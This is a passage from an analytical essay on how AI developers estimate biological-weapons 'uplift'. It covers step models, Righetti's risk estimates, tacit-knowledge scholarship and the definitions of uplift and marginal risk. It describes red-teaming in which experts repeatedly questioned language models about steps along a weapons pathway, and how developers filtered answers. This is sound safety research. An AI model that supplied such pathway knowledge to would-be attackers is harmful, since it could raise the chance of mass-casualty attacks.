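A made-up example shows why the size of the help matters less than where it falls. Imagine a project with four stages. Planning has a 0.8 chance of success, obtaining materials 0.5, laboratory work 0.1 and final use 0.25. These numbers are invented and describe no real weapon. If success at one stage tells us nothing about success at another, the chance of completing the whole project is

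0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.01,

or one in a hundred.

If an AI model makes the project's planning perfect, the overall chance of success rises from 0.01 to 0.0125, a gain of a quarter and the most that better planning can add. If the model instead doubles the chance of success in the laboratory, from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance doubles to 0.02, although four laboratory attempts in five still fail. A tester who assessed each stage separately might be much more impressed by the perfect plans.

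The example leaves out the work of fitting the stages together. If this work succeeds one time in five, regardless of how the stages turn out, it becomes a fifth factor of 0.2.

| Help from the AI model | Chance with four stages | Chance with integration added | Multiple of the chance without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Planning made perfect | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 1.25 |
| Laboratory success doubled | 0.02 | 0.004 | 2 |
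| Laboratory success and final use both doubled | 0.04 | 0.008 | 4 |

The added factor makes every chance five times smaller but does not change the multiples in the last column. Two people could therefore agree that a model doubles the danger but disagree by a factor of five about its size. That disagreement affects marginal risk, the expected harm that releasing the model adds. Doubling laboratory success adds 0.01 to the overall chance in the four-stage version, but only 0.002 once integration is included. Someone who leaves out a stage in which the model gives no help can still get the relative uplift right, but will overstate the marginal risk.

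The reverse mistake is to include too many stages. If an analyst divides a project into twenty stages and gives each a seemingly generous even chance of success, the estimated chance of completing the project is about one in a million. Dividing the same project into five stages, again with an even chance for each, gives about one in thirty. The work itself does not determine the number of stages, so a long list of obstacles can look like strong evidence of safety only because the analyst divided the work into more stages.

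Multiplication also does not fit well with the idea of a binding barrier. In the example, doubling the chance of obtaining materials would help as much as doubling the chance of laboratory success. The laboratory step stands out only because it has the most room for improvement. Its chance of success could in principle rise tenfold, while the chance of success in planning could rise by no more than a quarter.

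In a different model, people's abilities are nested, so anyone who can do a harder stage can also do the easier ones. Suppose 100 people try the project. Eighty can do the planning, 50 can get the materials, 25 can manage the final use and 10 can do the laboratory work. Those 10 can do every stage, so 10 people complete the project, rather than the one expected if the abilities were independent. If a chatbot then teaches planning to the 20 who can't do it, none of them completes the project, because they still can't do the laboratory work. In this model, only help with the hardest stage increases the number of people who succeed.

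So the same four numbers give an overall chance of one in a hundred or one in ten, depending on how ability at one stage correlates with ability at the others. This correlation also determines whether help with planning raises that chance by a quarter or not at all, and testing the stages separately can't reveal it. In the nested model, once laboratory success passes 0.25, final use becomes the binding barrier, and further help in the laboratory no longer raises the overall chance.

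### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti's report attempts this arithmetic with real estimates. It considers one scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, try to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six quantities to get expected deaths per year, and estimates several of them separately for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

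| Quantity | Baseline | With AI help | Evidence, in Righetti's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | High |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Low |
| Success outside ideal conditions | Varies by group | Same | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year, per million | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Low |
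| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | High |

The column for AI help describes a hypothetical future system that crosses two capability thresholds. As a laboratory coach, it would raise the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology task in a controlled trial by 10 percentage points. As an operations coach, it would help people write attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. Righetti drew the estimates from case studies, interviews, comparisons with other fields and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

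Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people identify dangerous new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year. All these estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to about 13% with it, so the ranges overlap. The sevenfold increase is somewhat more certain than either estimate of the yearly chance, because some errors, such as one in the estimated chance that a release becomes an epidemic, would affect both scenarios equally and cancel out in the ratio.

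The number of people able to carry out the work rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises considerably less, because most of the newly able people don't have doctorates, and Righetti thinks such people are much less likely to try. Part of the rise in risk also comes from assuming that more people would try. The summary estimates double the share of people without doctorates who would do so, but leave operational success unchanged, even though the scenario includes an operations coach. Readers who doubt that AI would make more people try would therefore expect a smaller increase in risk.

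The numbers for the share of people who try are by far the smallest in the table, at less than one in a million each year. In this model, the total stays low mostly because hardly anybody wants to do such a thing. Motive also affects how long people keep going. Righetti estimates that, of those who would put in a month's effort, about a third would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. These guesses rest on old terrorist plots and the survey, and Righetti checks them against data on how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The comparison is odd, but it's hard to think of better data. An AI model that helps only very persistent people would therefore change little. To raise the overall success rate by much, it would have to help novices succeed before most of them give up.

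Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are reassuringly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers made them while reviewing the report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same estimates from people who had never seen it.

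The difference could still affect a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, the amount OpenAI's safety policy uses to define severe harm. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 additional deaths come to about $50 billion. With uncertainty this large, I wouldn't rely on the model to determine whether a system crosses such a threshold. It is more useful for identifying which assumption two people disagree about, and readers can enter their own assumptions in Righetti's online version.

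The model also helps clarify a disagreement that is smaller than it looks. In Eden and colleagues, Jacques Hymans calls the lone terrorist who produces a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". Righetti's baseline amounts to one such epidemic in roughly 670 years, which in practice is not far from Hymans's view. But it still gives a serious figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year, because a very small chance is multiplied by a very large harm. Anyone who takes Hymans literally and puts the chance at zero will calculate no added risk from AI, however much AI multiplies that chance.

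Many of the experts whom Righetti interviewed said that no single hard step would currently block every attempt, and that removing any one barrier would not guarantee success. Several compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most things. On this view, biology has no equivalent of fissile material, and help that weakens several barriers at once deserves the most attention. As the last row of the invented example shows, doubling the chance of success at either of two stages doubles the overall chance, but doubling it at both multiplies the overall chance by four.

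### Where the chain breaks

Because stages are rarely independent, each probability being multiplied should be the chance of success among people who have already passed the earlier stages. Testers can't easily measure that, so they recruit ordinary volunteers for each task. The few people who would get through a difficult laboratory stage are probably better than average at the next one, so multiplying the volunteers' results would understate the chance of finishing. Righetti's separate estimates for people with different training partly address this problem, though people within each group still vary a lot.

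Hymans argues that the governments and groups that most want these weapons are the least likely to succeed, because they routinely violate the norms that scientists need in order to work well. If he is right, multiplying the average person's ability by the share of people who would try overstates the risk. The same pattern might hold for lone attackers, although Hymans's evidence concerns organisations.

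A single skilled recruit can make several stages easier. An experienced microbiologist who joins a group might improve its planning, laboratory work and choice of equipment, and would also notice when something had gone wrong. A chatbot might do this too, since the same model is available at every stage. If evaluators found in separate tests that it doubled success in the laboratory and in final use, they might report two modest results without noticing that together they meant a fourfold increase. But the model's errors could also carry over from one stage to the next. A novice who trusts a wrong answer during planning may ask the same model to explain the resulting failure and get an explanation based on the same mistake.

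Failure at a stage need not end the attempt. If laboratory work succeeds one time in ten and a person can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is about 65%, assuming the tries are independent. They seldom are, because somebody who misunderstands a procedure will tend to fail in the same way again. Feedback can make later tries more likely to succeed, so an AI model that is good at diagnosing mistakes could help a great deal even if it did nothing for the first try. Because people can retry, a trial that records only whether they succeed by a deadline does not separate their skill from the number of tries they had time for.

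A group can also bypass a stage by stealing what it would otherwise have to make, or by getting it from a sympathetic government. Each route has its own chain of steps, and the overall danger depends on all the routes, so a model of one route usually gives a minimum. Righetti covers only small groups and says the estimate might therefore be better read as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. Alternatives can also reduce the biological risk. Most people who want to kill have simpler means available, and Righetti suggests this as a reason few would persist for long with biology.

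The most basic criticism is that development isn't linear. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) summarises McLeish and Nightingale's 2007 argument that policy on dual-use research assumes a "linear model", in which a scientific finding passes more or less directly into a technology. Studies of innovation find that a working technology depends much more on organisation. In a weapons programme, every stage from research to final testing needs its own people and division of labour, and these teams have to cooperate, often by sending work back to an earlier stage. Egert gives an example from civilian virology, a controversial eight-page paper in *Science* whose team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and another four carrying it out.

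Marris and colleagues found that none of the 21 publications citing McLeish and Nightingale's article mentioned this argument, although it was central to the article. They believe that institutions that promote science find the argument uncomfortable because it makes science less important to innovation. The count is good evidence that people overlooked the argument, but it doesn't do much to explain why. A simpler explanation is that most of the publications cited the article for something else.

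How much the criticism matters for AI depends on whether integration behaves like the fixed factor of 0.2 in the invented example. If it does, the critics are right that step models exaggerate the danger, but the relative uplift from an AI model stays the same. But the factor may not be fixed. Someone who gets through a stage by following a chatbot's instructions may not understand the result well enough to adapt it for the next stage, so integration could get harder as individual stages get easier. Or the model might help to hold a project together. Montgomery recalls that an early draft of Ouagrham-Gormley's book used the term "transactional engineers" for people who connect different parts of an organisation and make sure that it keeps what they learn. A chatbot that had followed a project from the beginning could perhaps do a little of this, though testing one person on one task would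 not show whether it can.

A person working alone has no teams to integrate, but must have all the knowledge that a state programme would spread across several teams, with whatever help a chatbot can give. Righetti's model has no separate factor for coordination. This is a reasonable simplification for groups of one to five people, since the estimate of laboratory success already covers a procedure from beginning to end, but it would be a serious omission in a model of a state programme with hundreds of staff.

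### An agent that spreads by itself

Righetti's scenario also assumes a different kind of weapon from the old programmes. Armies that wanted predictable effects mostly looked for a weapon that would not spread. The quantity delivered limits the harm such a weapon can do, so the programmes had to produce a great deal of it, keep it stable and build something to disperse it. Those late stages caused many of their worst difficulties. An agent that passes from person to person multiplies after release, so quantity and delivery matter much less, and a threat model based on such an agent can drop some late stages or reduce them almost to nothing.

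This makes the historical record less reassuring. The American bombs that failed to meet military requirements and the Iraqi bombs that would have destroyed their own contents are evidence of difficulties at stages that the new scenario mostly leaves out. The record is still relevant to the earlier work, which Soviet virologists needed years to learn, and to the problems that secrecy causes.

But while the scenario drops some stages, it adds a new uncertainty. The attacker has to choose an agent that will spread, and most releases might die out. Righetti estimates that one in five would become an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%, and the report found no public estimate to compare this with. Past programmes don't provide one, because they were meant to produce a different kind of weapon and were too large. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the smallest of the five in Ouagrham-Gormley's book, had too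 many people working on its weapons to count as a lone attacker by Righetti's definition.

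## How the concepts reached AI developers

AI developers began testing their models against lists of weapons-related barriers in 2023. By then, biologists and security scholars had been arguing in much the same terms for more than a decade about synthetic biology, a branch of genetic engineering that tries to build biological functions from standard, reusable parts. Its founders promised to make biology easier to engineer, and people who worried about weapons asked who would find it easier.

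### An assault on tacit knowledge

For *What rough beast?*, Mukunda, Oye and Mohr (2009) held eight long interviews, six of them with prominent synthetic biologists, and then consulted more than 30 other people. Every synthetic biologist in the first round named de-skilling as one of the field's most important aspects. De-skilling happens when a technology lets less skilled people do what once needed experts. One founder described the tacit knowledge of the laboratory as "lore" and said that removing it was a major personal goal.

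Mukunda and colleagues considered tacit knowledge one of the most significant barriers to the spread of biological weapons, and they called synthetic biology a "sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for it. They illustrated this with a story from the First World War. France sent American factories the secret blueprints of its main field gun, but the factories could not make good enough guns until French workmen came to show them how. A modern automated factory, they wrote, would need only an emailed design file. The French case resembles what happened at Stepnogorsk. The automated factory illustrates a long-run claim that machines eventually replace the skill. Mukunda and colleagues conceded that ordinary progress in biotechnology had so far largely failed to do this for weapons work.

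Their forecast was milder than the word "assault" suggests. They expected minimal effects on security in the near term, modest advantages for attackers in the medium term, and both stronger defences and new ways to attack in the long term. They thought amateurs working at home were naive about laboratory basics and unlikely to cause serious harm, though this could change within ten years. The synthetic biologists they interviewed had every reason to believe in their own programme, so the interviews were better evidence of what the biologists wanted than of what they would achieve. The paper's stated subject was the "marginal effects" of further progress, which is close to the idea of marginal risk, but applied to a whole field of science instead of one product.

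### The five myths

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, quoted the "assault" sentence as an example of a story that policymakers repeated without checking. They drew on years of attending meetings in both fields, on a review of documents and on a one-day workshop with 23 participants in London. They identified five "myths":

- Synthetic biology is de-skilling biology and making it easier for terrorists to exploit.
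- Amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment.
- Cheaper DNA synthesis will make it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
- Synthetic biology could be used to design radically new pathogens.
- Terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties.

They used "myth" to mean an assumption that seemed so obvious that nobody asked for evidence, rather than a falsehood. Besides skill, the list covers material (the third item) and motive (the fifth).

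Against the first myth, they cited studies of iGEM, a student competition in which teams of undergraduates design biological systems and try to make them work in living cells. If standard parts had made laboratory skill unnecessary, these teams should have been able to do without it. But they relied heavily on senior academics, and students with biological training did most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to split time between computer modelling and the laboratory gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics. Another observer watched two teams' experiments fail repeatedly, partly because the standard parts often did not work as described.

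The amateurs were also less formidable than their reputation suggested. Their main organisation had more than 2,000 members, but far fewer experimented regularly, and most of those worked in shared community laboratories.

This is good evidence that de-skilling had not happened by about 2011, when the second observer was writing, but weaker evidence about whether it could happen. The student who left the laboratory ran out of time, but a person with a year to spare would not face the same deadline, and unreliable parts may improve. Jefferson and colleagues also report an analogy from their workshop, that engineers build airliners from standard parts but this does not let an ordinary member of the public build one. The analogy works well for projects that need a large organisation, but less well for someone who would settle for a crude weapon, which has to work only once, whereas an airliner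 has to carry passengers safely every day.

Drew Endy, one of the founders of synthetic biology, proposed a sharper test in a Twitter exchange that Marris and colleagues reproduce. He asked what fraction of the student teams could recreate a disease-causing virus if the competition's rules allowed it. Claire Marris answered zero, since the teams were unlikely to have the tacit knowledge. Endy called that wishful thinking and asked whether the workshop had taken account of a decade of technical advances. Neither disputed for long that making a pathogen was different from making a weapon, but they could not settle the number, and nobody could responsibly have run the experiment. Still, Endy had changed a quarrel about the nature of a field into a question about how many people with a certain amount of training would complete a defined task. Later trials of AI models took the same form.

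### A term that went missing and changed its meaning

In their companion paper, Marris and colleagues searched the policy literature on synthetic biology and biosecurity since 1999 and found almost no discussion of tacit knowledge. The term did not appear in any of six influential reports, including one from the US National Research Council with more than 300 citations. A report can discuss training and experience without using the sociologists' term, but Marris and colleagues also looked for the idea in other words and found only a few exceptions.

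One of the exceptions was by Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons. His *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011) distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge and treated the difference as central to the security risk. When Marris and colleagues counted, this article had five citations, whereas his 2006 article, which never mentioned tacit knowledge, had 96. Even per year, the older article had drawn about seven times as many. In *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, Engel-Glatter noticed the same neglect of tacit knowledge in a dispute over whether journals should publish the methods of two influenza studies. She wrote that sociologists had discussed how much unwritten skill it takes to repeat such work, but that their discussion had not reached the public debate.

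When officials took up the term, they changed its meaning. A background paper for meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention said web-based technologies were "facilitating the transfer of tacit knowledge" through online communities, and added that kits were making it easier for less skilled people to do work that once required training. Marris and colleagues object that only weak tacit knowledge can be passed on through online communities, and that a kit does not give its user practical skill. They are right about kits, but their objection to online communities is less convincing, because people who answer one another's questions are in contact even if they never work in the same lab.

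A later background paper, citing Revill and Jefferson, described a "growing tacit knowledge requirement" as a new trend. Marris and colleagues object that tacit knowledge is an ordinary part of all science and so cannot be a recent development. The treaty's delegates had thus received one paper suggesting that the barrier was falling and another suggesting that it was rising. Both could be partly true if written advice spreads more easily while new equipment demands new skills, but the papers would have had to specify which kind of tacit knowledge each was describing.

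"De-skilling" changed its meaning within a single day at the London workshop. After a talk by Ouagrham-Gormley, a synthetic biologist said that many of the problems she had described would go away because the field was now engineering. This alarmed security experts. Other synthetic biologists then explained that de-skilling only meant making the work more systematic, as the Industrial Revolution had done, and that the work would still take a team and solid infrastructure. Marris and colleagues conclude that synthetic biologists play down tacit knowledge when they promote the field and emphasise it when someone calls the field dangerous. Some of the inconsistency was disagreement between different people, as they partly acknowledge. But AI companies face the same temptation, since they advertise a model as an expert assistant to scientists and then have to explain how much expertise it would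 give to anyone else.

### Questions along a pathway

The concepts reached at least one AI developer through a contractor. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, began working with AI developers in February 2023, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked it to red-team language models. Red-teaming means trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a system to find its weaknesses. Casagrande (2023) described this work to a Senate forum that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*.

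Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about what Casagrande called "critical knowledge gaps along the entire technical pathway". This is a step model turned into an examination. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. A member of the team with postdoctoral experience in a relevant field judged that they could solve common laboratory problems at a postdoctoral level. (Gryphon later wrote evaluations that developers could run repeatedly.)

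In a second test, the team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that errors would be less of a problem for the next generation of models, and that a study done a year earlier would probably have found the risk low. The models had improved, but the inference about errors was at least premature, given how often models gave wrong advice in the later Active Site trial.

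Casagrande cautioned that red-teaming could show that a model supplied certain knowledge, but not that the knowledge was enough to let somebody do anything, or that a search engine or a library would have been a worse source. Gryphon therefore also worked with RAND on a preliminary study in which some teams planned an attack on paper with a language model and others with only the internet. Casagrande also described workshops at which more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed the "knowledge barriers" that a future model might help people overcome.

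His statement therefore included a step model, barriers and a baseline, though he did not use the terms "tacit knowledge" or "uplift". He also said little about hands-on skill, management or the strain of secrecy, which are hard to test by asking questions.

### Knowledge that is not on Google

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that certain steps in using biology to cause harm involve "knowledge that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and require specialised expertise (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic and its outside experts had found that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that in two to three years, without safeguards, models would fill in "all the missing pieces" and greatly widen the range of people capable of a large-scale attack.

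Amodei's testimony contains a step model, a baseline and something that sounds very much like tacit knowledge. But knowledge may be missing from Google because it is in an obscure paper or a classified report, because nobody has written it down, or because it is a physical skill. When Amodei said that AI models were filling in some of the steps, he was describing knowledge that somebody could put into words. The senators could not tell from his statement how much of the barrier that knowledge made up.

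The phrase "missing pieces" also suggests that a person who has all the pieces has the finished puzzle. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are largely programmes that had most of the pieces but could not fit them together.

According to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), Amodei said at the hearing that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons. His written text referred to a wider range of actors, which could also include trained biologists who lack one speciality. Novice and expert uplift are different claims and need different experiments to test them.

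Three years had passed since the hearing by July 2026, but the evidence does not show whether his forecast was right. Models scored well on benchmarks but did not clearly help the novices in Active Site's trial. His forecast also applied only if there were no safeguards, and companies have since added them.

The next day, the company published more about its method. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. Staff began by defining a threat model, which specified what kind of information is dangerous, how people would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be. They noted that causing harm often requires someone to "string together many pieces of accurate information".

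Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs ten correct answers and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and the user cannot recognise them, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. At 95% accuracy, it is about 60%. A modest improvement on single questions can therefore greatly increase the chance of getting a whole chain right, and a tester who looked only for one alarming answer would miss this. The same reasoning shaped Anthropic's safeguards, which the company hoped would make it harder to collect the whole chain by filtering answers.

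Anthropic wrote in a post that models without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with "solely having internet access", and could enable tasks that the person could not otherwise do. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly quickly. Both are forms of uplift, though Anthropic did not use the word. They are not equally serious, because saving a skilled person a month may change little, while getting an unskilled person past the barrier that stops them may change the outcome. For its next experiments, the company proposed measuring the speed-up compared with a search engine. It did not mention tacit knowledge in the post. Outsiders could not check the results because Anthropic regarded the detailed findings as sensitive.

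### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced a distinction that the companies' documents lacked. Sandbrink argued that language models mainly lower barriers, by making existing abilities available to more people. Biological design tools, models trained on biological data to design proteins and other biological agents, mainly raise the ceiling, which is the worst harm a capable group could cause. In terms of Righetti's model, language models increase the number of people able to succeed, and design tools increase the deaths that follow a success. Sandbrink expected the two effects to combine as language models made design tools easier to use.

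He also used Revill and Jefferson's categories to ask which kinds of tacit knowledge an AI assistant could affect. He thought an assistant might have little effect on bodily skill, at least until laboratory robots did more of the work. It could supply weak tacit knowledge, such as small adjustments that scientists rarely write down. It might also replace some collective tacit knowledge, because a single model can draw on many disciplines.

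Sandbrink's claim about collective knowledge is the most doubtful of the three. Jefferson and colleagues give two accounts of this knowledge. The first is that it comes from bringing together experts from different disciplines, some of whom a broadly trained model could plausibly replace. The second, which they take from Vogel, is that it comes from experts continuing to work with one another, and a model trained on all their papers has not taken part in that work. His conclusion follows much more easily from the first account than from the second.

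Ouagrham-Gormley had collected failures to show how hard the work is. Sandbrink went through some of them and asked whether a chatbot would have helped. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist, for example, seems to have misunderstood a basic point about the organism he was working with, and ChatGPT could explain it when Sandbrink tested it in June 2023. This is a fair use of the record, and Sandbrink acknowledges that the group failed for other reasons too. But correcting one mistake would only have taken the group to the next difficulty, and by Ouagrham-Gormley's account it failed at every stage.

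Sandbrink took up her argument that secrecy makes large teams hard to coordinate. AI systems that let a small group do a large team's work could therefore especially help a covert programme. He also noted that an assistant might encourage more people to try by making success seem more achievable, which would raise the risk even if it helped none of them. He called most of these risks speculative and asked for careful studies of how much "uplift" models give compared with the internet.

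### How readers received *Barriers to Bioweapons*

Ouagrham-Gormley's book was also read on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom take AI risk seriously. Readers there passed it on as a corrective to the belief that biological weapons are cheap and easy to make, though not all of them shared her confidence that the barriers would remain despite new technology. A forum post sharing her interview with Hear This Idea also recommended another organisation's profile of catastrophic pandemics "for balance". In the interview transcript, a section on how AI could change biological risk directly follows one on why tacit knowledge is so hard to transfer.

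She answered that AI does not remove the barrier. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of the interview, new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. She had made the same argument about synthetic biology. It is stronger for a laboratory machine than for a chatbot, because a machine that breaks down usually cannot explain what went wrong, while a chatbot can at least try, even if its explanation may be wrong.

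Other readers compared the book with their own experience. *Book review*, a blog post about it, describes a routine laboratory task that the reviewer kept remembering, which was "not an unsolved problem" but was hard to work out without hands-on expertise. Such a memory cannot show how much a chatbot would have helped, but it may explain why people who have worked in a laboratory find the idea of tacit knowledge more persuasive than others do.

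### Influence and resemblance

It is tempting to draw a line from Polanyi through Ouagrham-Gormley to Anthropic, but the documents support only parts of it.

| Document | "Barrier" | "Tacit knowledge" | "Uplift" | Earlier biosecurity scholarship it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | No | No | No | None named |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | No | No | No | None named |
| Casagrande, December 2023 | Yes | No | No | None named |
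| Sandbrink, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ouagrham-Gormley; Revill and Jefferson |
| Pannu and colleagues, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A National Academies list of barriers |

The last row refers to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They took a list of bottlenecks and barriers that a US National Academies panel drew up in 2018 and wrote beside each one how AI might now reduce it. This is the clearest case of borrowing, because they reused the older list item by item. Their table also has the older list's limits, since its items are technical and do not include an organisation's inability to manage its own scientists. They do mention in the text that an attacker would need tacit knowledge, equipment and time.

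Sandbrink's bibliography makes it equally clear that he drew on earlier work. But it lists only his sources, so it cannot establish that AI companies learned the concepts from him.

For the companies, the best evidence is the contract. Casagrande names Anthropic as the developer that first approached Gryphon. Anthropic and Amodei mention only unnamed biosecurity experts, but the dates match, and it would be surprising if Gryphon were not among them. Its staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity, so they could have brought the idea of a pathway with knowledge gaps without citing anybody. They could also have reached it without reading any sociology, since most people who have trained in a laboratory know that papers leave things out. The resemblance between Amodei's "knowledge that cannot be found on Google" and Polanyi's remark is therefore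 not evidence that one led to the other. (Ideas that pass between people who work together tend to leave no footnotes, as students of tacit knowledge would expect.)

### Why a developer could use them

The synthetic biology debate used the same concepts but produced few tests, partly because synthetic biology is a collection of gradually improving tools that researchers cannot withhold from a control group. A language model is a single product whose developer controls access to it. Researchers can give it to one group and withhold it from another, ask it the same question thousands of times, or compare it with an earlier version. The developer also has to decide whether to release the model, and so needs some answer about its risks by a certain date.

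The question "Could this model help a terrorist?" is too vague to test. A step model divides it into questions about particular tasks, and a baseline provides a comparison for each one. Testers can then focus most on the tasks that are barriers, and the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge suggests where written help should stop working. They can look for proxy tests of those tasks that don't require building a weapon.

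The questions easiest to put to a chatbot also had an advantage. Gryphon could write a question about a technical step in an afternoon, whereas a test of whether a frightened group would share its mistakes might take months to design. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, based on conversations with experienced laboratory workers, calls such knowledge the missing factor in AI biological risk assessments. An earlier essay in the same series, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, attributes the gap to AI researchers starting with ways AI could help, while biosecurity practitioners start with the factors that most limit an attempt.

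The word "missing" is too strong for Sandbrink, who discussed tacit knowledge at some length, but it fits the July 2023 documents well. A developer who starts from what the model can do will find many tasks where it is useful, but it takes an experiment with people to find out whether any of those tasks was holding them back. According to Casagrande, nobody had yet run a large enough experiment of this kind in December 2023.

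## Uplift and the choice of a baseline

### Where the word came from

Several fields used the term "uplift" before anybody applied it to chatbots. In marketing, it means the extra business that a campaign causes. A shop might post a voucher to 10,000 customers, withhold it from another 10,000 picked at random, and compare what the two groups buy. If 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second buy a coat, the uplift is one percentage point, since about 400 of the first group would presumably have bought one anyway. Uplift modelling, a branch of statistics, tries to predict which customers a voucher will sway, so that the shop doesn't have to send it to people who would buy regardless.

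Military planners use "uplift" more loosely. A "capability uplift" is an improvement in what a force can do, often after it buys equipment or trains people, and a "troop uplift" is an increase in troops. British officials similarly speak of an uplift in money or armed officers for counter-terrorism policing. The idea is more common in biosecurity writing than the word itself. Mukunda and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2009 about the "marginal effects" of synthetic biology.

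The AI use of the term can't be traced to any of these others. The marketing sense is the closest, because it depends on a control group and its statistics carry over almost unchanged. But "uplift" is also an ordinary English word for an increase, and someone who had never heard of voucher experiments could easily have picked it.

AI companies' documents now use "uplift" in both the strict and the loose sense. In the strict sense, reporting an uplift requires a comparison. In the loose sense, uplift can be an expert's informed opinion about a difference that nobody has measured. Anthropic, for example, asks expert testers to work with a model for a while and then score its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a score of 4 means that few experts in the world could have given the same help.

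### From uplift to marginal risk

Here p is an outcome without the model, and pₐ is the same outcome with it. The outcome might be the share of people who succeed or their average score.

- Uplift as a difference: pₐ − p
- Uplift as a ratio: pₐ ÷ p

The two formulas can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model raises the number of people who succeed at a very hard task from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, and another raises success at an easier task from 400 in 1,000 to 800 in 1,000. The first model has the larger ratio (5 against 2) but a much smaller difference (4 extra successes per 1,000 people against 400). Ratios are convenient in a step model because the ratios at successive stages multiply. Differences are more useful for planning for the consequences because they count the additional successes. Readers cannot work out one number from the other unless the report also gives the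 starting figure.

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, represents the risk from deliberate misuse of biology as a list of triplets (Sᵢ, Pᵢ, Cᵢ), where Sᵢ is a scenario, Pᵢ is the probability that the people in it carry out every step, and Cᵢ is the consequence if they do. Each scenario is paired with one in which the same people also use AI, with probability Paᵢ and consequence Caᵢ. AI raises the risk if it increases the probability or the consequence without reducing the other enough to cancel the increase.

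A yearly figure also needs the number of attempts, which we can call Aᵢ without AI and Aaᵢ with it. The marginal risk is then the sum, over all scenarios, of

(Aaᵢ × Paᵢ × Caᵢ) − (Aᵢ × Pᵢ × Cᵢ).

In the trials that follow, uplift refers only to the middle term, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose there is one attempt every ten years, with a 1% chance of success and 10,000 deaths if it succeeds. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A model that doubles the chance of success adds another 10. If twice as many people also try because of the model, and the newcomers are as able as the rest, the total becomes 40 and the marginal risk is 30. No trial with volunteers would detect the increase in attempts, because the researchers ask every volunteer to try.

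The terms also affect one another. Walsh points out that a more severe disease might be harder to obtain, which lowers P, and might also provoke a stronger public health response, which lowers C. Analysts therefore often hold all but one term fixed. This makes the calculation possible, but it leaves out reactions such as the stronger public health response.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging models that anyone can download by their marginal risk. They asked analysts to set out the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence that the model adds to the risk, how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the estimate. An uplift trial supplies evidence for only one item on that list. If hospitals learned to detect outbreaks sooner, an attack would do less harm in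 every scenario and the same model would pose a smaller marginal risk, but volunteers in a trial would score the same.

### Six trials scored on written work

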